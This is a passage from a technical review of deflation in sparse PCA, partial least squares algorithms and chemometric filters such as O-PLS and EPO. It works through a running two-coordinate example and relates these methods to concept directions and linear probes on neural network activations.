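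VarA = 100 · ‖(I − P₁)P_A w‖²,

where P_A projects onto the span of the deflated data in which the search found w, and P₁ projects onto the span of the original data. The second component above, (0, 1), has an AngD of 45 degrees and a VarA of 50%.

Camacho and colleagues suggest computing AngD for every component. Components that share no variables with others can then be interpreted one by one, with caution if the angle is very large. Components that overlap but are orthogonal are also safe for the usual plots. Among components that overlap and are not orthogonal, the analyst should trust only those with a low VarA. In the paper's experiments, limits of 20 degrees for AngD and 20% for VarA seemed reasonable, but they say both limits need more research.

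Neither diagnostic detects the transfer of variance. In the three-variable example, p₁ lies within the span, so its AngD is 0 and removing it creates no variance outside the data. The next sparse direction could use the correct pair of variables or the wrong pair, and both candidates have an AngD of 15 degrees and a VarA of 0, so both would pass.

### Which concept directions leave the span

Researchers often have fewer labeled prompts than an activation has coordinates. *Before the Choice* (2026) trained a probe on 2,625 examples in a 5,376-dimensional activation space. The examples span less than half of the dimensions, so a random direction would have about half its squared length outside the span. Whether a concept direction lies partly outside the span depends on how the researcher computes it.

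*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) computes mean-difference directions from activations with 2,304 coordinates. Such a direction is a weighted sum of activations, so it lies in their span. Projecting it out keeps the activations within that span, so the next mean difference lies there too. The same is true of a least-squares probe with a penalty on the sum of squared weights, and of a probe trained from zero weights by plain gradient descent, because each update is a weighted sum of activations. Deflation with these directions therefore creates no variance outside the original span, and both diagnostics are zero in every round, however much variance moves between coordinates.

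Like a sparse component, a probe trained with a sparsity penalty can end up partly outside the span. A probe with random starting weights can too, because plain gradient descent never changes the part of the weights outside the span. Optimisers that rescale each coordinate separately, such as Adam, can also move a probe out of the span. The direction may also come from different data, like the neutral-text components that Sofroniew and colleagues projected out of their emotion vectors. In that case, variance outside the span is not necessarily an artefact of the method, because the model's activations may well vary along the direction on other prompts. Collecting more activations would show whether they do, and these don't need labels.

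With more inputs than coordinates, noisy data normally span the whole space, so AngD and VarA are zero for every direction. A milder version of the fault remains, however. If the two equal variables in (a, a) differ by a tiny amount of noise, the data span the plane, but projecting out (1, 0) still leaves almost exactly (0, a) and raises the variance along (0.707, −0.707) from nearly 0 to about 0.5. AngD and VarA don't detect this because they don't distinguish a direction with almost no variance from one with a lot.

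### Tests with known components

Part II tests the algorithms on an artificial data set that simulates five mixtures of three compounds, measured at 20 wavelengths. Each compound's spectrum is a sparse loading, and its concentrations in the mixtures are the scores. The spectra overlap, and the data contain no noise.

Four of the six algorithms deflate with the loading. They combine two search methods, penalised matrix decomposition (PMD) and group-wise PCA (GPCA), with two kinds of subtraction, plain and orthogonalised projection. PMD limits the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many of them to zero. GPCA finds groups of correlated variables and confines each component to one group. The other two algorithms avoid this deflation. One is a version of PMD that requires each new score to be orthogonal to the earlier ones, and the other is a method by Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani that fits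 all components together.

| Algorithm | VarA, component 2 | VarA, component 3 | Accuracy, loading 2 | Accuracy, loading 3 | Variation left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMD, projection | 20.4% | 77.5% | 0.915 | 0.478 | 2.0% |
| PMD, orthogonalised projection | 17.2% | 68.1% | 0.931 | 0.602 | 1.5% |
| GPCA, either projection | 51.1% | 37.9% | 0.818 | 0.859 | 1.9% |
| PMD, orthogonal scores | – | – | 0.925 | 0.987 | 3.2% |
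| Zou's method | – | – | 0.916 | 0.953 | 4.2% |

Accuracy is the absolute cosine of the angle between the estimated and true loadings, so 1 is a perfect match and 0.478 means an angle of 61 degrees. VarA has no clear meaning for the two algorithms that do not deflate.

The contamination began with small errors in the first loading. All six algorithms estimated it with an accuracy of at least 0.975, but none selected exactly the ten wavelengths at which the first compound has a signal, and their estimates were 9 to 11 degrees outside the span. Since sin²θ is about 0.03 at 10 degrees, projection turned only about 3% of the variance along the first loading into artefact, but 3% of a large component can be a large share of a smaller one. The PMD rows are the fairest comparison because their search methods are nearly the same. In those rows, replacing projection with orthogonal scores raised the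 accuracy of the third loading from 0.478 to 0.987. Orthogonalised projection, which prevents removed directions from re-entering, raised it only to 0.602.

The failure required overlap. On a second data set, whose two compounds shared no wavelengths, all six algorithms recovered everything perfectly and VarA was zero.

Scores were sometimes accurate even when loadings were poor. GPCA's third loading was 31 degrees off, but its third score had an accuracy of 0.996, higher than for PMD with orthogonal scores (0.913) or Zou's method (0.965). A direction can therefore measure a quantity well across a data set even if its loadings are a poor guide to which variables carry that quantity.

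To see whether the spectra were a special case, Camacho and colleagues generated 100 random data sets, again without noise, each with 50 samples, 200 variables and five sparse components. They gave the algorithms the true number of non-zero coordinates, or for GPCA the right number on average. The directions found by the two methods without loading deflation stayed close to the span of the data. With loading deflation, the angle between the directions and that span grew from one component to the next until the directions were almost entirely outside it, and in some data sets VarA reached 100% for the fourth and fifth components. Both loadings and scores were much less accurate than without deflation. The test is severe because noise-free data with five components span only five of the 200 dimensions, so almost any error in a loading takes it outside that span. Activations from a few thousand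 varied prompts span far more dimensions.

In both experiments, the algorithms that fitted the data better recovered the components less well. In the table, the deflating algorithms left 1.5–2.0% of the variation in the spectra unexplained, compared with 3.2–4.2% for the other two, which had more accurate third loadings. Camacho and colleagues conclude that captured variance, the usual measure for judging sparse PCA, is not generally valid. The same caution applies to Mackey's percentages for the timber and gene data. But a better fit did not always mean a larger error. Among the deflating algorithms, PMD with orthogonalised projection had the best fit and was still more accurate than plain projection on every loading.

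The paper's one real data set consists of nuclear magnetic resonance spectra of 23 mixtures, with 634 variables each. The mixtures contain five chemicals in known concentrations: two short peptides, the amino acid phenylalanine, the sugar maltoheptaose and the alcohol propanol. Camacho and colleagues extracted five components using PMD with projection deflation and set the sparsity of each from the spectra of the pure chemicals, which an analyst would not normally have. Even so, the first component roughly matched one of the peptides, the fifth roughly matched propanol, and the other three had little or no resemblance to any of the five chemicals. The method also recovered the concentrations poorly.

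The diagnostics worked here, giving fairly low values for the first and fifth components and higher values for the rest. The fifth component came after four rounds of deflation and was still among the best, so late components are not necessarily bad. The paper tested only this algorithm on the mixtures, so it doesn't show how much better a method without deflation would have done.

### Remedies and their costs

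In *All sparse PCA models are wrong, but some are useful. Part III*, Camacho, Smilde and colleagues (2025) recommend using either orthogonal scores or orthonormal loadings (loadings of length 1 at right angles to one another) to avoid large artefacts. Zou's method uses orthonormal loadings. It computes each score with a sparse weight vector and reconstructs the data with a separate, dense loading. Only the loadings have to be orthonormal, so the weights stay sparse. Del Pia and Zhou note that standard orthogonalisation may not preserve sparsity. Camacho, Smilde and colleagues rate Zou's method as the best of those in their series.

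In the poster *All sparse PCA models are wrong, but some are useful*, Camacho, Smilde and colleagues report that very sparse components from this method can leave a large share of the variance out of the model. They propose another statistic, VarH, to measure that share.

Part III also says that both remedies restrict the possible solutions in a "poorly understood way". Part of the difficulty is that overlapping components may not be unique. If two loadings use exactly the same variables, the analyst can rotate them among those variables and fit the data equally well. A constraint then picks one of these solutions, but the fit cannot show whether it is the true one. Camacho and colleagues suspect that this ambiguity contributed to the errors in the first loading of the overlapping spectra, where even the algorithms without deflation chose some wrong wavelengths.

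Requiring orthogonal scores also assumes that the true scores are orthogonal. This holds for xa and xb, which are independent, but not for the overlapping spectra, where the first compound's true scores are not orthogonal to those of the other two. This may be why PMD with orthogonal scores found the third loading so accurately but not the third score. A set of prompts in which true statements also tend to be formal would violate the assumption in the same way.

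## Extracting directions that predict a label with partial least squares

PCA and sparse PCA look for directions of high variance without using labels. Partial least squares (PLS) looks for directions that covary with a response, which can be a measured quantity or a yes-or-no label, and deflates the data after finding each one. *Improvements to PLS Methodology* (Bissett, 2015) traces the method to Herman Wold, who published it in 1975 for economic models. Chemists adopted it in the 1980s to calibrate instruments, and they also use filters based on it to remove unwanted variation from spectra.

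PLS connects two directions that researchers already extract from activations. For a two-class label, the first PLS direction is the mean-difference direction. After enough rounds of deflation, the PLS directions together give the same prediction as a least-squares probe.

### The algorithm for one response

The standard algorithm is called NIPALS, for nonlinear iterative partial least squares. del Val, Berrendero and Suárez (2023), in *Relation between PLS and OLS regression in terms of the eigenvalue distribution*, set it out for a single response y. The data matrix X and the response both have mean zero, and each round has four steps:

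1. **Weight.** Find the covariance of each column of X with y and scale the resulting vector to length 1: w = Xᵀy / ‖Xᵀy‖.
2. **Score.** Multiply the data by the weight: t = Xw.
3. **Loading.** Regress each column of X on the score: p = Xᵀt / (tᵀt).
4. **Subtraction.** Replace X with X − tpᵀ and return to step 1.

Steps 3 and 4 are score deflation, so each new score is uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. To predict y, the analyst regresses it on the scores and can calculate each coefficient q = yᵀt / (tᵀt) separately because of this. Bissett notes that deflating the response as well as the data does not change the result.

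Step 1 picks the unit vector whose score has the largest covariance with y, and covariance depends on more than how well the score predicts y. As del Val and colleagues write it,

cov(t, y)² = var(t) · corr(t, y)² · var(y).

PLS therefore favours directions whose scores have high variance, as PCA does, and also correlate with the response. In the running example, with activations (S+N, N) and response S, the direction (1, −1) isolates the concept. Scaled to length 1, it gives the score 0.707S, which has a correlation of 1 with S but a variance of only 0.5, so its covariance with S is 0.707. The direction (1, 0) gives the score S+N, which has a correlation of only 0.707 with S but a variance of 2. Its covariance with S is 1, so PLS chooses (1, 0) over the direction that isolates the concept.

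### One concept, two components

In the first round on (S+N, N), the covariances of the two coordinates with S are 1 and 0, so the weight is (1, 0) and the score is S+N. The subtraction is then the same as in the earlier score deflation with (1, 0). The loading is (1, 0.5), and (0, (N−S)/2) remains.

The second coordinate now has a covariance of −0.5 with S, so the second weight is (0, −1) and the second score is (S−N)/2. Subtracting this component leaves both coordinates at zero.

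| | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight w | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Score t | S+N | (S−N)/2 |
| Loading p | (1, 0.5) | (0, −1) |
| Coefficient q | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share of the variance of S explained | 50% | 50% |
| Activation left afterwards | (0, (N−S)/2) | (0, 0) |

The prediction is exactly S, since t₁/2 + t₂ = (S+N)/2 + (S−N)/2 = S. This equals the first original coordinate minus the second, so PLS has found the least-squares probe (1, −1). But it needed two components for one concept, and each component's score mixes S and N equally.

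The second component exists because score deflation moved some of S into the second coordinate. If the analyst had projected out (1, 0) instead, nothing left would have covaried with S, and the search would have stopped after one direction. This does not harm prediction, because the second score supplies exactly the correction that the first one needs. But it would be a mistake to treat the second component as a second place where the network stores S.

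### Weights that apply to deflated data

The second weight, (0, −1), produces the score (S−N)/2 only when it multiplies the deflated activation. Multiplied by the original activation, it gives −N, which is unrelated to S. A researcher who saved (0, −1) as "the second direction for S" and applied it directly to new activations would measure −N instead of the intended score.

The vector that gives the second score from the original data is (0.5, −1), since 0.5(S+N) − N = (S−N)/2. In general, if the columns of W are the weights and the columns of P are the loadings, the vectors that apply to the original data are the columns of

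R = W(PᵀW)⁻¹.

For the second component, r₂ = w₂ − (p₁ᵀw₂)w₁. In the example, p₁ᵀw₂ is −0.5, so r₂ = (0, −1) + 0.5(1, 0) = (0.5, −1).

*The HPPLS Procedure*, a manual for the SAS statistics software, warns that NIPALS defines each factor on a different set of variables, which makes the weights difficult to compare. It does not recommend correcting this by hand, because another algorithm, SIMPLS, avoids the problem. SIMPLS (de Jong, 1993) computes every score directly from the original variables, without constructing deflated data. It finds the same components as NIPALS when there is one response, and slightly different ones when there are several.

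SIMPLS deflates the vector of covariances between the data and the response. In each round, it removes the part of this vector that lies along the loadings found so far. In the example, the vector is (1, 0) and the first loading p₁ is (1, 0.5), so removing the part along p₁ leaves (0.2, −0.4), which has the same direction as (0.5, −1). This works because a vector r gives a score uncorrelated with the first score t₁ exactly when r is orthogonal to p₁.

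Eigenvector, which sells PLS software, decided to display R by default whichever algorithm the user selects. Its *Different kinds of PLS weights, loadings, and what to look at?* (2009) explains that R applies to the original data, and adds that W and R are usually similar. However, similar vectors can have very different scores. In the example, w₂ and r₂ are only 27 degrees apart, but on the original activations the scores along them have correlations with S of 0 and 0.71, respectively.

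Eigenvector also discusses whether to look at weights or loadings. An analyst who treats the scores as measurements of something real should look at the loadings, which show how each variable varies with that thing, while one who uses PLS only to stabilise a regression should look at the weights.

The same choice arises for a concept in activations, between the mean-difference direction and the probe. The first PLS weight consists of the covariances between the coordinates and the response. Regressing each coordinate on the response gives the same vector up to scale, so the first weight is also the loading of the response. In the example that loading is (1, 0), because raising S by 1 raises the first coordinate by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The probe (1, −1) still gives the second coordinate a large weight, because subtracting that coordinate cancels N. The mean difference is therefore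 the better choice for finding which coordinates change with the concept, and the probe for measuring the concept.

### Orthogonal scores or orthogonal loadings

PLS has had two versions from the start. Wold and colleagues developed one with orthogonal scores and non-orthogonal loadings, while Harald Martens developed one with orthogonal loadings and non-orthogonal scores (Ergon, 2009, *Re-interpretation of NIPALS results solves PLSR inconsistency problem*). Martens's version multiplies the original data by the NIPALS weights and uses the same weights as loadings.

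In the example, Martens's loadings are (1, 0) and (0, −1), which are orthogonal. His scores are S+N and −N, which have a correlation of −0.71. The score −N is useless for predicting S by itself, but adding it to S+N gives S. Wold's scores, S+N and (S−N)/2, are uncorrelated, but his loadings, (1, 0.5) and (0, −1), are not orthogonal. Inge Helland proved in 1988 that the two sets of scores always span the same space, so both versions make the same predictions.

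They differ in what they leave behind when the analyst stops before using up the data, as analysts nearly always do. Pell, Ramos and Manne (2007), in *The model space in partial least squares regression*, complained that NIPALS then becomes inconsistent, because it computes the regression vector in one space and reconstructs the data in another. They found the same fault in SIMPLS but not in Martens's version. The example shows the problem after one component:

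| | Wold's version | Martens's version |
|---|---|---|
| Regression vector | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Reconstructed activation | (S+N) × (1, 0.5) | (S+N) × (1, 0) |
| Residual activation | (0, (N−S)/2) | (0, N) |
| Correlation between score and residual | 0 | 0.71 |

In Wold's version, the regression vector lies along (1, 0), while the reconstructed data lie along (1, 0.5). The shortest vector that fits S from the reconstructed data is (0.4, 0.2), whereas Wold's regression vector is (0.5, 0). On the original activations, (0.4, 0.2) gives the prediction 0.4S + 0.6N, and (0.5, 0) gives 0.5S + 0.5N. Bissett compared the two formulas on a wine aroma data set and found differences too large to neglect.

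The dispute matters for outlier detection because outliers are commonly identified by their large residuals. Pell and colleagues gave a numerical example in which the choice affected which outliers were detected. They also found that the discrepancy is generally larger with fewer components, though adding components doesn't always shrink it.

Ergon agreed that the inconsistency exists but thought that replacing the software would be "far too dramatic". His repair changes only the last round. NIPALS computes a loading in each round to make the next score orthogonal. No score follows the last round, so the analyst can skip its loading and subtract the last score times its weight instead. With one component, the analyst subtracts (S+N) × (1, 0), which leaves Martens's residual, (0, N). The scores stay orthogonal and the regression vector stays the same.

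The drawback is that the last score is no longer independent of the residual. In the example, the residual N has a correlation of 0.71 with the score S+N. In *PLS works*, Bro and Eldén (2009) considered this a good reason to keep the usual residuals. With the alternative, variation that the model uses for its prediction can make a residual large. An input with an extreme value of N would have a large residual even though N affects the prediction (S+N)/2.

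Wold, Høy and colleagues (2009), in *The PLS model space revisited*, rejected the charge of inconsistency and said that the critics had posed a different model. Martens signed the paper, although his was the version that the critics had cleared. Manne, Pell and Ramos (2009), in *The PLS model space*, replied that NIPALS cannot recover its own decomposition from the data reconstructed from it. This happens in the example, where running NIPALS on the reconstructed activation, (S+N) × (1, 0.5), gives the weight (0.894, 0.447) instead of the original (1, 0).

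Bissett concludes that both approaches are valid and use different projections. This seems right, and the choice is the familiar one between score deflation and projection deflation. Wold computes the residual by regressing out the scores, while Martens computes it by projecting out the weights.

### Why one concept can need many components

How many components PLS needs depends on the covariance matrix C as well as on the label. Let c be the vector of covariances between the coordinates and the response. The least-squares probe is C⁻¹c, and PLS approaches it without inverting C. Del Val and colleagues show that PLS with L components gives the best least-squares prediction among all weight vectors that are combinations of

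c, Cc, C²c, …, Cᴸ⁻¹c.

These combinations make up the Krylov subspace of order L. The first vector, c, weights each coordinate by its own covariance with the response. Multiplying by C spreads the weight to coordinates that covary with those already included. In the example, c is (1, 0) and Cc is (2, 1), so the second coordinate gets weight only because it shares N with the first. The combination 3c − Cc is (1, −1), which is the least-squares probe.

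The vector c can be split into parts along the eigenvectors of C, and each multiplication by C scales every part by its eigenvalue. If c lies along a single eigenvector, Cc points in the same direction as c, and one component is enough. Parts with different eigenvalues scale by different amounts, which changes the direction and adds a dimension. Parts with equal eigenvalues add only one dimension between them. The maximum number of components is therefore the number of distinct eigenvalues whose eigenvectors carry some of the covariance with the response, as *A unified framework for the study of the PLS estimator's properties* (2014) states.

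In the example, the eigenvalues of C are 2.618 and 0.382, and c has a part along both eigenvectors, so PLS needs two components. If the network had computed (S, N) instead of (S+N, N), the activations would contain the same information and the label would be the same, but C would be the identity matrix. The identity matrix has only one distinct eigenvalue, so a single component would predict S perfectly. The number of components, like the number of rounds in repeated erasure, is therefore a poor measure of how many parts a concept has.

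In real data the eigenvalues are rarely exactly equal, so the exact count is usually large and the practical question is how quickly PLS gets close to the probe. Del Val and colleagues show that the squared distance between the two sets of predictions after L components is the smallest possible value of

Σ Q(λᵢ)² λᵢ ξᵢ²,

where λᵢ is an eigenvalue, ξᵢ is the part of the least-squares vector along its eigenvector, and Q is any polynomial of degree at most L with Q(0) = −1. To make the sum small, Q has to be near zero at all the eigenvalues that matter. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line and can cross zero at one cluster of eigenvalues. A parabola can do so at two.

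Their simulations followed this pattern. Each data set had 1,000 samples of 30 variables, and the response was a random weighted sum of the variables plus a little noise. With all 30 eigenvalues in one tight cluster, a single component predicted the response very accurately. With two clusters, the distance from the least-squares solution fell sharply at two, four and six components, and with three clusters it fell sharply at three and six. Convergence was slow when a cluster was close to zero, because Q must equal −1 at zero but be close to 0 at the nearby cluster.

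Low-variance directions are also the hard case in the running example. After one component, Q(λ) = λ/2 − 1, and the squared distance is 0.5. About 95% of this distance comes from the eigenvector with the smaller eigenvalue, 0.382, whose score follows S more closely than the other eigenvector's. If a probe can read a concept mainly from low-variance directions, PLS will tend to need several components to capture it.

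Word vectors show the same effect. In *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) constructed a response that depended on a single direction, which accounted for 70% of the response's variance. They used a common rule that chooses the smallest number of components whose held-out fit is within one standard error of the best. The rule usually chose two components with 300 independent coordinates, and five or six with real 300-dimensional word vectors. The rule probably chose a second component for the independent coordinates because their covariance matrix in a sample of 4,000 is not exactly the identity.

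Léger and Chatelain (2025), in *High-Dimensional Partial Least Squares*, prove that PLS can also duplicate a component or produce a spurious one when there are many variables and many responses. Their analysis excludes PLS with a single response.

### Testing each component

Since the number of components doesn't show how many parts a concept has, one might at least ask whether each component predicts anything. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki propose a test that works as follows:

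1. Split the inputs at random into two halves.
2. Fit one PLS component on the first half, predict the response in the second half, and compute the correlation r between the predictions and the true values.
3. Repeat this for J random splits, convert each r to z = arctanh(r), and compute

t = z̄ / (s · √(1/J + n₂/n₁)),

where z̄ is the average of the z values, s is their standard deviation, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the training and test halves. A large t is evidence that the component predicts the response.

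The term n₂/n₁ corrects for reusing the same inputs in every split. With 50 splits into equal halves, the square root is about 1.01. If the splits were independent, it would be 0.14, and t would be seven times as large.

To test a later component, the analyst first removes the earlier ones from both the data and the response, then repeats the procedure on what is left. The tests follow the order of extraction and stop at the first component that fails. If every test is valid, this limits the probability of accepting any false component to the chosen level, such as 5%. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki prove that guarantee for a simpler variant that splits the data once and uses only the training half for deflation. For the version with repeated splits, they rely on simulations.

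They recommend the formula only when there are at least 25 inputs and the first principal component of the standardised variables accounts for no more than a third of the variance. For other data they offer a slower test that shuffles the response, but its guarantee covers only the first component. They haven't tried any of this on probes of a neural network's deeper layers.

Their main example is valence, meaning how pleasant a word is. They used 300-dimensional word vectors to predict the valence ratings of 13,365 English words. Two components explained 60.1% of the variance in held-out words, three explained 61.9% and four explained 62.5%. An analyst who wanted a simple model would stop at two. But the third and fourth components were highly significant, with p-values of about 10⁻²⁴ and 10⁻¹¹, and the single-split variant accepted all five components it tested. With more than 13,000 words,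 the test can detect real improvements that are too small to matter much in practice.

The scores and weights are often hard to interpret, so analysts rotate them. Varimax, a popular method, turns the axes within the space the components span until each axis has a few large loadings and many small ones. Rotation leaves the joint prediction unchanged, because a regression on the rotated scores can reproduce any prediction from the original scores. Evidence that the components together predict the response therefore still holds after rotation, but evidence for an individual component does not carry over to the new axes.

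In the running example, the PLS scores S+N and (S−N)/2 each explain half the variance of S. If we scale them to variance 1 and rotate them by 45 degrees, the new scores are S and N. The first explains all the variance of S and the second explains none, although together they predict S exactly as well as before. So we can't call both rotated axes significant just because both original components were.

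In the valence data, the first rotated axis ran from words like "violations" and "injuries" to words like "elegant" and "lovely". The third ran from technical words such as "industrial" and "storage" to words such as "blessings" and "compassion". Lenartowicz and Plisiecki interpret the third axis as a correction to the first, which they say overestimates emotionally charged words and underestimates technical ones. To check whether any label would have produced the same axis, they compared it with the third axis for arousal, meaning how exciting a word is. In English, the two axes shared none of their top 20 words at either end. In Spanish they shared many at one end, so the evidence that the axis is specific to valence is weaker there. The significance test also does not cover the interpretation of the axes, which depends on reading word lists.

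Lenartowicz and Plisiecki warn that later components can improve the prediction without being separate causes. In their example, x₁ and x₂ each have variance 1, their covariance is 0.5, and the response equals x₁ plus independent noise. The variable x₂ has no effect on the response but covaries with it through x₁, so the first PLS weight is proportional to (1, 0.5). PLS then needs a second component to cancel the contribution of x₂, even though the response has only one cause.

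Conversely, several causes can end up in one direction. In a simulation with word vectors, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki built the response from three planted directions. PLS recovered one direction in the planted space well, with an average cosine of 0.91, but the cosines for the other two were about 0.1 or less. In another simulation, they planted a main direction and a second one that reduced the response. The second rotated axis was significant in 80–100% of runs, but its average cosine with the planted second direction never exceeded 0.29. A single response contains only the weighted sum of its causes, so even a perfect fit cannot identify the separate directions. Recovering them requires other information, such as a label for each.

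## Filtering out unwanted variation in spectroscopy

A spectrometer measures how much light a sample absorbs at each of several hundred wavelengths. Chemists use the resulting spectrum to estimate how much of a substance the sample contains, but the spectrum also changes with the temperature, the instrument and the other substances present. Since the 1990s, chemists have developed filters that remove this unwanted variation before they fit a regression. These filters keep the concept that the labels describe and remove other variation, whereas LEACE and other erasure methods remove the labelled concept.

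To a good approximation absorbances add up, so a spectrum is

x = y·s + g·n + noise,

where y is the amount of the substance, s is its spectrum at unit amount, and g and n are the amount and the spectrum of the nuisance. The running example has this form, since (S+N, N) = S·(1, 0) + N·(1, 1). It can stand for a spectrum with two wavelengths, where the substance absorbs only at the first and the nuisance affects both equally.

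### Filters based on the response

Orthogonal signal correction (OSC), which Wold and colleagues (1998) introduced in *Orthogonal signal correction of near-infrared spectra*, needs a calibration set of spectra X with known amounts y. The analyst looks for a score t = Xw with as much variance as possible, subject to tᵀy = 0, then removes it by score deflation, replacing X with X − tpᵀ, where p is the loading. The analyst also subtracts (x·w)p from each new spectrum x. Since t is orthogonal to y, deflation doesn't change the covariances between the spectra and y, as *Feature selection using distributions of orthogonal PLS regression vectors in spectral data* shows: (X − tpᵀ)ᵀy = Xᵀy − p(tᵀy) = Xᵀy.

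Several algorithms for OSC followed, and some of them produced scores that were not quite orthogonal to y. Trygg and Wold (2002), in *Orthogonal projections to latent structures (O-PLS)*, proposed a method with the same aim that builds on PLS:

1. Compute the first PLS weight w, score t and loading p, as NIPALS does.
2. Take the part of the loading orthogonal to the weight, wₒ = p − (wᵀp)w, and scale it to length 1.
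3. Compute the score tₒ = Xwₒ and its loading pₒ = Xᵀtₒ / (tₒᵀtₒ).
4. Replace X with X − tₒpₒᵀ, and repeat for as many components as desired.

The score tₒ is always orthogonal to y, because tₒᵀy = wₒᵀXᵀy and Xᵀy points along w, which is orthogonal to wₒ. In the running example, w is (1, 0) and p is (1, 0.5), so wₒ is (0, 1) and tₒ is N. Its loading is (1, 1), and subtracting N·(1, 1) from the data leaves (S, 0). One PLS component then predicts S perfectly, whereas two are needed without the filtering.

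### Filters based on a separate experiment

External parameter orthogonalisation (EPO) doesn't use the response at all. Roger, Chauchard and Bellon Maurel (2003), in *EPO-PLS external parameter orthogonalisation of PLS application to temperature-independent measurement*, wanted to measure the sugar content of fruit regardless of its temperature. Their filter works as follows:

1. Measure the same few objects at several temperatures.
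2. Subtract each object's average spectrum from its own spectra. The sugar content of an object is constant, so the differences come from temperature.
3. Run PCA on the differences and put the first k directions into the columns of a matrix G.
4. Replace X with X(I − GGᵀ).

This is projection deflation with directions from another data set. In the example, the differences are multiples of (1, 1), and projecting out that direction leaves (S/2, −S/2). This removes N, but also some of the signal. In general, the substance's spectrum s keeps a share sin²θ of its squared length, where θ is the angle between s and the nuisance subspace. Here θ is 45 degrees, so the share is one half. Chemists call what remains the net analyte signal. If s lies within the nuisance subspace, nothing remains. Each extra direction in G can only reduce the signal further, so the choice of k matters.

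The loss makes predictions more sensitive to noise. Suppose each wavelength also has independent noise with variance σ². To recover S from (S/2, −S/2), the analyst has to subtract the second coordinate from the first, which gives an error variance of 2σ². If N never varied, the analyst could use the first unfiltered coordinate alone, with an error variance of σ². Any linear predictor that ignores N must be orthogonal to (1, 1), so the error variance would be just as large without the filter.

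The two kinds of filter differ most when the calibration data are poor. The table shows what remains of (S+N, N) after each filter is applied in three situations.

| Filter | N independent of S | N has a correlation of 0.5 with S | N constant in calibration, varies later |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-PLS | (S, 0) | (1.5S, 0.5S) | (S+N, N) |
| EPO | (S/2, −S/2) | (S/2, −S/2) | (S/2, −S/2) |

When N is correlated with S, O-PLS removes only N − 0.5S, the part of N that is uncorrelated with the response. The rest of N stays in the data, so the second wavelength appears to respond to the substance. When N is constant during calibration, O-PLS removes nothing. A regression on those data would use only the first wavelength, so it would predict S+N once the nuisance began to vary. EPO gives the same result in all three columns because it estimates the nuisance from other data.

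Boulet's (2010) thesis on calibration, *Contribution des informations expérimentales et expertes à l'amélioration des modèles linéaires d'étalonnage*, explains the difference between OSC and EPO by distinguishing useless from harmful information. OSC removes variation that is useless for predicting y, which PLS can handle by itself. EPO removes variation that harms the predictions, even where it overlaps with variation that is useful for predicting y.

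### Do the filters improve predictions?

*Direct Orthogonalization* (Fernandez Pierna, Massart and colleagues, 2001) tested direct orthogonalisation, a method closely related to OSC, on four sets of industrial spectra. The method builds factors from the variation in the spectra that is unrelated to the response and subtracts them. One data set contained 84 samples of polyether polyols, which are ingredients of polyurethane. The response was the hydroxyl number, a measure of their OH groups. The table gives the number of PLS components at the first minimum of the cross-validation error, the error at that point, and the error on 24 separate test samples.

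| Factors removed | PLS components | Cross-validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1.719 | 1.748 |
| 1 | 6 | 1.684 | 1.747 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.556 | 1.744 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.504 | 1.731 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.587 | 1.715 |

Each factor removed reduced the number of PLS components needed by exactly one, so the total of factors and components was always seven. The test error fell by less than 2%. The total was also constant in each of the other three data sets, where the filter did not improve predictions. The test error rose slightly on two sets of polymer spectra, and on gasoil it rose from 1.469 to 1.836 with four factors removed.

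The filter did make the polyol data easier to look at. Before filtering, the first principal component mainly separated two types of product, and the second followed the hydroxyl number. The filter's first factor removed 79% of the variance, after which the two product clusters largely merged and the new first component followed the hydroxyl number. Fernandez Pierna and colleagues add that ordinary PCA and PLS plots already contained this information.

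O-PLS followed by PLS gives exactly the same predictions as PLS alone. *Further investigations on the relationship between the OPLS preprocessing and the NAS* (Boulet and Sabatier, 2020) reviews the proofs. *PLS post-processing by similarity transformation* (Ergon, 2005) had already shown that transforming the components of an ordinary PLS model after fitting it gives an equivalent result. The O-PLS filter therefore rearranges the model without adding information.

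Filters with a separate source of information about the nuisance can do better. Barry Wise and two colleagues at the software company Eigenvector compared several in *Orthogonalization Approaches for Data Preprocessing with Pharmaceutical, Petrochemical and Remote Sensing Applications*. On spectra of pharmaceutical tablets, EPO reduced the test error from 3.35 to 2.40. A softer filter, which shrinks the nuisance directions instead of deleting them, reduced it to 2.16. But extended least squares, which deletes directions like EPO, increased it to 4.58, even though it had the lowest error on the calibration data. So a filter that uses information about the nuisance can still make the model worse, and you can't tell from the calibration error whether it has.

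### Is O-PLS easier to interpret?

Since O-PLS can't improve predictions, its supporters recommend it for interpretation. IUPAC, the international body for chemical terminology, includes improved interpretability in its definition of the method. With a single response, the analyst has only one predictive component to examine, however many orthogonal ones are removed. Wise and Shaver, in *Are O-PLS Models Really More Interpretable?*, illustrate the advantage with mixtures of five hydrocarbons. An ordinary PLS model for heptane needed five components, and the first captured 91% of the variance in the spectra but only 8% of the variance in heptane. After O-PLS filtering, the regression vector looked more like the spectrum of pure heptane.

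Wise and Shaver also found that the O-PLS component depended strongly on how the concentrations were correlated. In a simulation with ten proteins, only four of which affected a disease, chance correlations distorted this component more than they distorted the ordinary regression vector, even with 2,000 samples.

The advantage and the weakness both arise because O-PLS leaves Xᵀy unchanged. The weight of its predictive component is therefore the first PLS weight of the unfiltered data, which an analyst can compute without a filter. Like the mean-difference direction, which it equals for a two-class label, this weight shows which coordinates vary with the response, including those correlated with it only by chance or through another substance.

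Indahl (2017), in *The O-PLS methodology for orthogonal signal correction*, challenged the claim of easier interpretation. Boulet and Sabatier agree, warning that a filtered spectrum can acquire features of other substances and lose features of the one of interest. They also used O-PLS to remove increasing numbers of components from spectra of wheat, apricots, grapes and one unidentified product. After 5 to 40 components had been removed, depending on the data, the filtered spectra all had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in size. A single wavelength then predicted the response about as well as PLS on the whole spectrum. A wavelength's ability to predict the response after filtering is therefore poor evidence that the substance absorbs there.

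### Filtering before cross-validation

Cross-validation leaves out some samples, fits the model to the rest and predicts the ones left out, to estimate how well the model will predict new data. The estimate is valid only if the left-out responses played no part in fitting. Wise and colleagues complain that analysts often apply OSC to the whole data set first and cross-validate only the regression, a practice they call "totally misleading".

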